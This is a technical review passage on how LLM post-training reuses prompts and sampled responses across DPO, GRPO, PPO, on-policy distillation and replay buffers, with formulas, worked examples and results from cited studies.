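Label errors can also affect training after a developer discards the pairs. *TPMM-DPO* notes that each policy carries over what it learned from wrong labels when it becomes the next reference model, and later rounds can amplify the mistakes. It therefore merges the weights of policies from several rounds into the next reference model, which improved stability and final performance when labels were noisy.

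Generating one batch of pairs from the current policy before training and mixing it with existing datasets costs less than labelling new responses continually. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents this as a compromise between that cost and the benefits of new responses. To choose the proportions, a developer could train two copies of the same policy, one on 20,000 new pairs and the other on 10,000 new and 10,000 old pairs, with the same reference model and number of updates. The comparison should include the skills that earlier rounds taught as well as average response quality, because the average could hide a loss like Llama 2's decline in rhyming.

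## Reusing prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses at every step, rather than once per round as in iterative DPO. Another epoch therefore repeats the prompts but not the responses.

Prompts can still become useless for training, because the policy eventually gets some of them right every time. How quickly this happens depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

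### Advantages within a group

In GRPO, which Kang and colleagues ran after SFT, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and A_i is its advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Responses whose advantage is further from zero have a stronger effect on the update.

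Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each group has eight responses.

| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard problem gets a strong push, and so does a rare mistake on an easy one. If all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. The prompt then adds nothing to this part of the update. (Some versions of the loss have other terms, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and these still apply.)

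### How a prompt wears out

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time also gives a signal in 34% of groups of eight. But a hard problem may become useful as the policy improves, while a problem it has mastered usually stays mastered.

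Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, counted these exhausted prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. After training, the 3B model gave only correct responses on 8.7% of the problems, the 7B model on 21.3% and the 32B model on 74.8%, so at most about a quarter of the problems could still give the 32B model a signal.

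A late epoch therefore provides much less training signal than an early one, even though it covers the same prompts. In GRPO, groups whose responses all receive the same reward stay in the batch with zero advantage, which shrinks the effective batch. DAPO filters these groups out, but only after generating them, which still uses compute.

### Repeating a subset of the problems

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated problems are as useful as new ones. They trained base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Every run in this test processed the same total number of problems, counting repeats. One run might use the full set once, while another might use a twenty-fifth of it 25 times. The subsets had the same mix of difficulty as the full set.

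In this setup, the error rate on 500 held-out problems did not get significantly worse with up to 25 repetitions, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100. In SFT on long reasoning traces, repetition beat fresh data by a wide margin at a fixed budget. Here it only matched fresh data, perhaps because the policy generates new responses even to repeated problems.

The size of the subset may matter as much as the number of passes. If the total were 50,000 problems, counting repeats, 25 passes would mean 2,000 distinct problems and 100 passes would mean 500. The batch size was 512, so each update in the second case would cover all 500. A developer with 50,000 distinct problems might be able to repeat them more often than one with 500.

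The result is less exact than it sounds, for two reasons. Tan and colleagues ordered the problems from easy to hard in every pass, so a run with 25 passes used the easiest problems 25 times, while a single-pass run used them only at the start, when they were most useful. Scores also varied across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the 7B models in the main experiments, so a small loss from repetition could go unnoticed.

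Tan and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per problem with 7B models, and groups of 32 gave the lowest error for a given number of distinct problems. They attribute this to larger groups giving more reliable advantage estimates. The responses in a larger group are also less likely to all get the same reward, so each problem stays useful for longer. But larger groups take more compute to generate, and smaller groups did better when compute was limited.

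Some runs may have overfit well before 25 passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove the code correct. Over about 13 epochs, the average reward was lower on validation prompts than on training prompts, and the run showed signs of over-optimization in its later part. The reward gave partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, so a rising reward did not always mean more verified programs. There was no comparison run on fresh prompts, so it is unclear how much of the reward gap and over-optimization came from repeating prompts.

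A high training reward may also be partly specific to the training prompts. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) periodically replaced the trained weight changes with a much simpler component of them. The model could still do well on the test set with a relatively low training reward, so reward above that level apparently added little to performance on new problems.

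### One problem for 2,000 steps

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reused a single mathematics problem throughout training. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the policy wrote eight responses to each copy. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6% and 35.9%. The team picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, so these scores are slightly inflated.

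One of the most effective problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do most of the steps but often failed at the last, computing the cube root of 2,048. The label was also slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its responses and 12.8 in 6%.

Accuracy on the training problem neared 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. Training on the sail problem raised the six-benchmark average by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on a geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

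The group formula helps explain how the policy can still learn from a problem it has already solved. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups are mixed, or about ten of the 128 in each batch. The rare mistakes in those groups have large negative advantages. Wang and colleagues also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150. They suggest that the bonus makes the policy try new ways of solving the problem, while the reward keeps its answers correct.

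The policy eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem. By then it had generated more than a million responses to one prompt. Its responses to the sail problem became a mixture of correct calculations and gibberish in several languages. But it still wrote readable solutions to test problems and scored 74% on MATH500.

This seems to conflict with the overfitting that Tan and colleagues saw at 100 passes, but the two papers make different comparisons. Tan and colleagues compared repeated problems with a large supply of new ones, whereas the one-problem experiment compared one problem with a set of 1,209 that was itself repeated about 106 times (1,000 steps at a batch size of 128). Test scores in the 1,209-problem run stopped improving significantly at about that point. One problem therefore matched a small set repeated about 100 times, which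 does not imply that one problem can replace tens of thousands.

Training on one problem does not save compute either, and Wang and colleagues note that it may need more than ordinary training. They also found the problem by first training on the full set for 500 steps and ranking the problems by how much accuracy on each had varied. This search was not essential, though, because 12 of the 14 problems they list raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points when used alone. The other two gave the policy almost no rewards, because one had a wrong label and the other was too hard.

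### Learning or elicitation

Much of the gain came from abilities the model already had but often failed to show. Before training, only about 60% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH500 put the final answer in the required box, and up to 40% ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. That alone raised accuracy to 65.0%. Better formatting could thus account for about 29 of the 37.6 points gained by training on the best single problem.

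Other results suggest the same conclusion. Training on the entropy bonus alone, with no reward, brought MATH500 accuracy to 63.4% within 20 steps. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2%.

The content of the problem still mattered. With the sail problem reduced to its cube root calculation, accuracy reached only 65.4%, about the same as with the format reward. A longer problem probably gives the policy more room to try different approaches. With the label changed to 4, a wrong answer that the policy could learn to give, accuracy was 57.0%, well below the result with the format reward.

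The starting model made the biggest difference. The table shows average scores over the six benchmarks, with the sail problem as the single example.

| Starting model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The Llama model gained little from either dataset, and in almost every setup its performance began to fall before step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on long reasoning traces, improved from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 47.9% with 16, but with one problem it got worse after about 100 steps. Models that have already learned to format and finish their answers seem to need a greater variety of problems.

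*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines improved it more. A mathematics problem contains no facts about chemistry, so the chemistry gains must come from general habits, such as working step by step, or from formatting.

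Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the ability to reason and that training on very little data can bring it out. This explanation is convincing for most of the gain. Pass@k could help classify the rest. If the base model solves the same problems when given hundreds of attempts and a readable format, training has mainly made its successes more frequent. If the trained model also solves problems that the base model never does, it has learned something new.

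### Replaying prompts of medium difficulty

Ordinary epochs return to every prompt equally often, although some are far more useful than others. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, return more often to the ones the policy solves about half the time. Their version of the advantage subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The expected strength of a prompt's signal is then proportional to

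$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 0.19 at a success rate of 25% or 75%, and 0.05 at 95%.

After each step, the method puts any prompt with a success rate between 25% and 75% into a buffer. A cooldown keeps the prompt out of the next ten steps. The trainer fills up to three quarters of each batch from the buffer, starting with the prompts closest to 50%, and takes the rest from the full dataset. After each reuse, a prompt returns to the buffer only if its new success rate is still in the range. It can return at most 15 times, after which it is available only through ordinary sampling.

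The buffer stores only prompts, so the policy always generates new responses. Measuring difficulty requires no extra responses because it uses the ones generated for training. Without fresh prompts, the policy would not train on easy problems and could lose the ability to solve them, and hard problems it had never attempted would never enter the buffer.

Baroian and Berger trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. Replay reduced the number of unanimous groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but the gains later levelled off and ordinary training caught up. Baroian and Berger attribute this to settings that reused prompts too aggressively. Up to 24 of the 32 prompts in a batch could be repeats, so the policy worked through the rest of the dataset slowly. Lowering that share during the run might preserve the faster early improvement and avoid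 the plateau, but the main experiments used one fixed setting.

They had tuned the cooldown on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the results did not carry over to other models. They warn against relying on this model family to test reinforcement-learning methods, because its accuracy improves so easily that even unsound rewards can appear to work. The warning also applies to the largest gains from training on one problem.

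### Getting a signal from solved prompts

Replay avoids solved prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues try to get a training signal from them again. Their simpler method adds an imaginary wrong response to a group in which every real response is correct. If there are 16 correct responses, each gets an advantage of 0.25 instead of zero, so training keeps reinforcing solutions the policy already finds. But solved prompts become more common as training continues, and these updates could come to dominate the others.

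Their main method, ERPO, makes the policy more likely to fail. It counts how often each prompt has produced only correct responses and raises the sampling temperature accordingly:

$$T = \min(T_0 + T_s H,\; T_{\max})$$

H is the number of perfect groups, T₀ is the usual temperature of 1.0 and T_s is the temperature increase per perfect group. For the 7B model, T_s was 0.05 and the maximum temperature was 1.4, so a prompt's temperature reached the maximum after eight perfect groups. For the trained 32B model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the share of problems with only correct responses from 74.8% to 34.8%.

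The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| DAPO with an imaginary wrong response | 32.1% | 41.7% |
| DAPO with ERPO | 31.9% | 42.8% |

ERPO gained only about one point with each model, but these models had the fewest solved prompts to recover. The team did not test ERPO on the 32B model, which had far more. It is also unclear what the policy learns from the extra mistakes. If it goes wrong at a temperature of 1.4 because of one strange token, learning to avoid that token may not help at the temperature people use in practice.

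A developer can also combine old problems into harder ones, as Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) do in *Composition-RL*. They build and check the new problems once, before training, and leave the algorithm unchanged. If the policy solves each of two problems 95% of the time, it would solve a combined problem that requires both about 90% of the time, and the share of mixed groups of eight would rise from 34% to 56%. Combining problems from different subjects also made training across subjects more effective.

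### Faulty checkers and learned reward models

All these methods depend on the checker being right. If it accepts some wrong answers, each reuse of a prompt gives the policy another chance to produce one and learn to repeat it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) suggests that the number of distinct prompts affects this risk. The study used checkers that accepted the correct answer and certain wrong ones. It kept the overall rate of false acceptances fixed and varied on how many prompts the checkers accepted the same wrong answer. Training suppressed wrong answers that were accepted on only a few prompts and amplified those accepted on many. All the prompts train the same weights, so rejecting an answer on some prompts lowers its probability on all of them, and accepting it on others raises it.

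A developer who trains on a handful of prompts therefore loses some of this protection. If a checker wrongly accepts an answer to one problem in 10,000, thousands of other problems can counteract the error, but there are no others to do so if the policy trains on that problem alone. It is worth checking the labels and the checker by hand before repeating a very small set. Fixing the right errors matters more than fixing many, since two repairs that removed the same number of false acceptances led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

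A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so eight responses to a prompt almost never tie, and the prompt still provides a training signal for GRPO when all eight are equally good. Late in training, that signal may consist mostly of the reward model's errors and biases. If four responses score 2.00 and four score 2.02, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four wrong and four correct answers. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.01 and +0.01.

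More passes over the same prompts could therefore make overoptimization worse. The experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues do not settle this, because they varied the reward models and the training setup but not how many times each prompt was used. A direct test would train one policy on 25,000 prompts once and another on 1,000 prompts 25 times, with the same reward model, and compare their true quality at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

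### One prompt with a teacher

On-policy distillation gets much more out of a single prompt. The model in training, called the student, writes its own responses, as in reinforcement learning. A stronger model, the teacher, then scores every token. The advantage of token y_i is

$$A_i = \ln \pi_T(y_i) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where the two terms are the log-probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token after the same preceding text. If the student gives a token a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −3.4. The signal vanishes only when the two models agree, so a problem the student always solves can still be useful.

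Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment that reused a single prompt, a randomly chosen calculus problem. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on many mathematics problems. After 20 steps with 256 responses each, the student roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. Thinking Machines contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where repeated training on one prompt often leads the model to memorize the final answer, especially if the model is large. However, the teacher had already learned from many problems, and the single prompt would not have been enough to teach it what it passed on to the student.

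Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, studied longer runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student. After 300 steps, the student averaged 68.5% on three mathematics benchmarks when trained on one problem and 69.8% when trained on about 17,000. By step 1,000, the gap had widened, with averages of 68.4% and 72.1%. Training on sixteen varied problems matched training on the full set over 300 steps.

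The researchers attribute this to the range of situations in which the student receives feedback. Every partial response is a new situation, and the student writes tens of thousands of tokens per step. The researchers used the teacher's internal representations to group the situations from full-data training into 200 clusters. Responses to one problem reached 71.5% of the clusters, and responses to 16 varied problems reached 98.9%. Prompts from general conversations, almost none of them about mathematics, also worked about as well as the full set of problems.

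On the same problem, distillation improved test accuracy more than twice as much as reinforcement learning over 1,000 steps. The answers in each reinforcement-learning group soon almost all agreed. The difference would probably be smaller for other models, because the student was the model that deteriorated after about 100 steps of one-problem training in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Distillation also needs a better model to learn from and trains the student to match it, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

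The evidence conflicts on whether a problem's difficulty matters. Fu and colleagues found that an easy, a medium and a hard problem all worked, including one the student never solved. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation* reports that harder problems produced larger gains, and that training on eight hard problems matched training on a set of 17,000. It attributes the advantage to the longer reasoning that hard problems produce. Fu and colleagues tried only one problem at each level, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of difficulty.

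Fu and colleagues also trained a student on 64 saved responses to one problem instead of new ones at every step. Accuracy rose for about 200 steps and then stopped rising. Final accuracy was lower when they used fewer distinct responses and repeated them to fill the same batch.

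## Taking several gradient steps on the same sampled responses

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the student learned less from saved responses than from new ones, but reusing saved responses avoids further sampling, which takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning on long reasoning. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), 1,000 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter model took 309 hours, of which 223 were spent sampling responses and only 27 updating the weights. In a test with a smaller model, making four updates per batch instead of one raised the updating time from 8 to 12 hours, in a run of nearly 120 hours.

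Extra updates therefore take little extra compute. Developers can get them by splitting a batch into minibatches or by making several inner passes over it (the PPO epochs mentioned earlier). The number of inner passes can be very different from the number of passes over the prompts in the same run. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on tool use, each step has 1,280 responses to 256 prompts, and four inner passes in minibatches of 64 give 80 updates. After 500 steps, the policy had made 40,000 updates and trained on every response four times, but had covered only three quarters of the prompts.

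### The probability ratio and the clip

After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with a ratio for each token:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Here π_old is the policy that sampled the response. Suppose it gave a token a probability of 0.50, and the updates so far have raised this to 0.65. The ratio is then 1.3. The current policy would choose the token 1.3 times as often at that position, so the token counts 1.3 times as much in the next update.

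Without a limit, the policy could keep moving on the evidence of a single batch. PPO and GRPO therefore maximize a clipped quantity for each token:

$$\min\left(r_t A,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

A is the response's advantage. The clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows what happens to a token whose probability started at 0.50.

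| Response | Probability now | Ratio | Effect of the token on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well rewarded | 0.65 | 1.3 | None |
| Well rewarded | 0.35 | 0.7 | Raises its probability |
| Poorly rewarded | 0.35 | 0.7 | None |
| Poorly rewarded | 0.65 | 1.3 | Lowers its probability |

In the first row, the clipped quantity is 1.2A whatever the exact ratio, so its gradient is zero. The token therefore stops contributing to updates that would move its ratio further in the rewarded direction, but clipping doesn't move the ratio back. Updates from other tokens can still move it past the limit because they change the same weights.

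The clip also restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Repeated updates can therefore make a likely token nearly certain, but can't make a rare one much more likely.

### How many inner passes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a run in which Anthropic trained on each sample four times, with the stated aim of improving stability. More recent experiments on reasoning models mostly suggest the opposite.

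The Skywork team ran the cleanest of these experiments, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on batches of 64 prompts with 16 responses each and making one, two or four updates per batch. They got the extra updates by splitting the batch in some runs and repeating it in others. With either method, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps, and test scores then stopped improving consistently. The run with one update per batch learned more slowly but ended with the best scores.

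Smaller minibatches can't explain the harm in the repeated runs, because every update there used all 64 prompts. They don't seem to be the main problem in the split runs either. When the team sampled only 16 or 32 prompts at a time and made one update per batch, entropy did not collapse, and these runs eventually overtook the split runs with the same minibatch size. The Skywork report therefore attributes the harm to training on responses from an older policy.

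With four updates on a split batch, raising the clip's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented the early collapse and improved test scores. This fits the clip's uneven treatment of rare tokens. At 1.28, however, entropy rose sharply and test scores were poor, so the useful range is narrow.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested up to 16 passes on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. They replaced the clip with a penalty:

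$$r_t A - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(r_t-1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and ε at 0.2, the gradient on a token is at full strength at a probability ratio of 1, zero at 1.2 and reversed at 1.3, so if the ratio passes 1.2, the gradient moves it back down. Training stayed stable over more passes than with GRPO. The policy's reward rose more slowly at first, but its final accuracy was about the same.

A much larger set of runs supports the same warning, though less cleanly. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 of their own runs on mathematics. They counted a run as failed if entropy collapsed or rose far above its starting level. With more than one update per batch, 23 of 29 runs failed, compared with 8 of 45 with one update. The runs also differed in their starting policies, rewards and batch sizes, and the count combines repeated passes over a batch with updates on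 separate parts of it. All 25 runs that made a single update on 1,024 responses were stable. Clipping can't explain this, because the ratio is exactly 1 when there is only one update before sampling again. Li and colleagues attribute the stability to small updates averaged over many responses.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a clear counterexample. GRPO with three passes and an adjusted clipping setting reached 17.8% accuracy, the best result in the comparison of one and three passes, and had barely declined when measured at step 103. The Skywork team's single-update run lasted 2,700 steps and pulled ahead only late, so several passes may suit short runs but not long ones. The source of the reward also matters. When the code policy trained on measures of its own confidence instead of checked answers, three passes tended to speed up its collapse. For one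 such reward, final accuracy was 8.3% with three passes and 13.9% with one.

### Stale responses without repetition

Responses can also go out of date when the policy is trained on each of them only once. This happens when a developer samples a very large batch and splits it across many gradient steps, or samples on one set of machines while training on another.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, making 256 updates in every run but varying the number of updates after each round of sampling from 1 to 64. PPO's win rate fell as that number grew, although one and two updates gave similar results. At the same distance from the SFT model, summaries were about equally good in all the runs, so stale responses seemed to slow PPO's training rather than make it produce a worse policy. Stale responses hurt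 an online version of DPO less than PPO, and hurt larger policies less than small ones.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested much longer gaps between rounds of sampling. Each run had 4,096 updates, with sampling either every 4 updates or every 1,024, which is only four times per run. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | Updates per round of sampling | Accuracy | Training time |
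|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 4 | 47.3% | 23.7 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 1,024 | 41.8% | 17.9 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, µ-GRPO | 1,024 | 48.0% | 18.1 hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO | 4 | 50.3% | 58.2 hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO | 1,024 | 41.2% | 23.6 hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, µ-GRPO | 1,024 | 48.2% | 25.9 hours |

Ordinary GRPO lost accuracy because the ratios of more and more tokens moved outside the clip range, so those tokens stopped contributing to the update. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored the early progress, but training later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to poorly rewarded responses. With a lower limit of zero, updates can repeatedly reduce the probability of the tokens in these responses. If one token's ratio falls to 0.0001, the current policy is far less likely to write the text that leads to the later tokens, but those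 tokens may still have ordinary ratios and continue to affect the update. Masking the text after the very unlikely tokens prevented the collapse, while masking only the unlikely tokens didn't. Their method, µ-GRPO, keeps the wide range and drops the whole of a poorly rewarded response once any of its tokens becomes that unlikely.

µ-GRPO matched or beat GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by about a third on average. Some resampling was still necessary, since accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 48.0% to 45.7% when all the responses came from the original model. These results don't conflict with the evidence against inner passes. Each response in µ-GRPO contributes to only one update, and the comparison has no run with a single update per round of sampling, which was the best setting in the Skywork experiments.

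A full correction for stale responses would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, but the products vary enormously. If the current policy is 2% less likely to choose each of 500 tokens, it is about 25,000 times less likely to write the whole passage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few responses with very large weights come to dominate the updates. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

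$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of ten. If one has a weight of 20 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about two. Huang and colleagues adjust the learning rate to the effective sample size, so that unreliable batches change the policy less, and report stable training on responses up to 128 steps old.

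### Replaying saved responses

A replay buffer keeps responses after their batch is finished and mixes them into later batches. Designs differ in which responses they keep and whether the old responses replace new ones or are added to them.

*RLEP* (2025) begins with an ordinary reinforcement-learning run. The resulting policy generates several solutions to each problem, and the method saves those that a checker accepts. A second run adds a few of the saved solutions to each group of new responses and computes the advantages over the mixture. If eight new responses are all wrong, they would normally provide no signal. Adding two saved solutions to the group gives those two an advantage of +2 and the wrong responses −0.5, so the policy can learn from a problem it can't yet solve, provided the earlier run solved it.

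*ExGRPO* (2025) builds its buffer during a single run and focuses on the quality of what it replays. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a replay method meant to preserve diversity, used ExGRPO with settings under which replay starts only once the policy solves 35% of a batch, and old responses then fill half of each minibatch. For each prompt, ExGRPO picks the correct solution with the lowest entropy, and it retires prompts that the policy solves every time. Choosing low-entropy solutions probably filters out lucky guesses, but it also favors wording the policy is already likely to produce, which could narrow the policy's range of solutions.

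RePO, another method from 2025, can replay all saved responses, the most recent ones, the ones with the highest rewards, or ones chosen to keep rewards varied, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The last option addresses groups in which every response gets the same reward.

Later designs put more weight on age. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, discard responses past a certain age, keep all new responses in every batch and add old ones with large advantages. Their method beat both GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks with three sizes of Qwen3 base model. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports success with a priority that decays as a response gets older.

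Limiting the age of saved responses matters for the advantage as well as for the ratio. Suppose a saved response was the only success among eight, and the policy now solves the same problem seven times out of eight. If the buffer keeps the original advantage, the update will weight the old solution about seven times as heavily as a new correct one.

How much compute replay saves depends on whether old responses replace new ones or are added to them. If old responses made up half of every batch in Skywork's 32B run and this halved sampling time, the 309 hours would fall to about 198. The real saving would probably be smaller, because sampling time depends heavily on the longest response in a batch. Adding old responses to a full batch of new ones, as Yoo and colleagues do, saves no sampling per step, so it helps only if the policy learns more from each step. *ReFlow* (2026) warns that replay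 reduces the demand for new responses but doesn't guarantee better training overall. Baroian and Berger replay only prompts, because saved responses bring back the reasoning of older, less capable policies.

### Why demonstrations tolerate more passes

In SFT, every pass over a demonstration pushes the probability of each of its tokens towards 1, so the next pass still pushes up a token that has already risen from 0.50 to 0.65. In reinforcement learning with a clip at 1.2, a well-rewarded response stops pushing up a token that started at 0.50 once its probability passes 0.60. To bring that probability close to 1, the policy has to sample new responses several times, and the reward has to favor the token each time.

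The weight of a replayed response can also shrink as the policy improves. In a group of two saved correct solutions and eight new responses, each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.53 if one new response is correct, +0.33 if seven are, and zero if all eight are. SFT doesn't reduce a demonstration's weight in this way, so it keeps training on the demonstration even after the model can solve the problem in other ways.

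Despite these limits, policies often deteriorate after two to eight passes over sampled responses, while models trained on long reasoning traces can improve for dozens of passes. One reason is that reinforcement learning also makes poorly rewarded responses less likely, which can be very destructive, as experiments by Tian and colleagues show. Another is that the policy must generate its own future training data. Lower entropy can help a model finish a long solution after SFT, but in reinforcement learning it makes the responses in each group more alike, which leaves the policy less to learn from.
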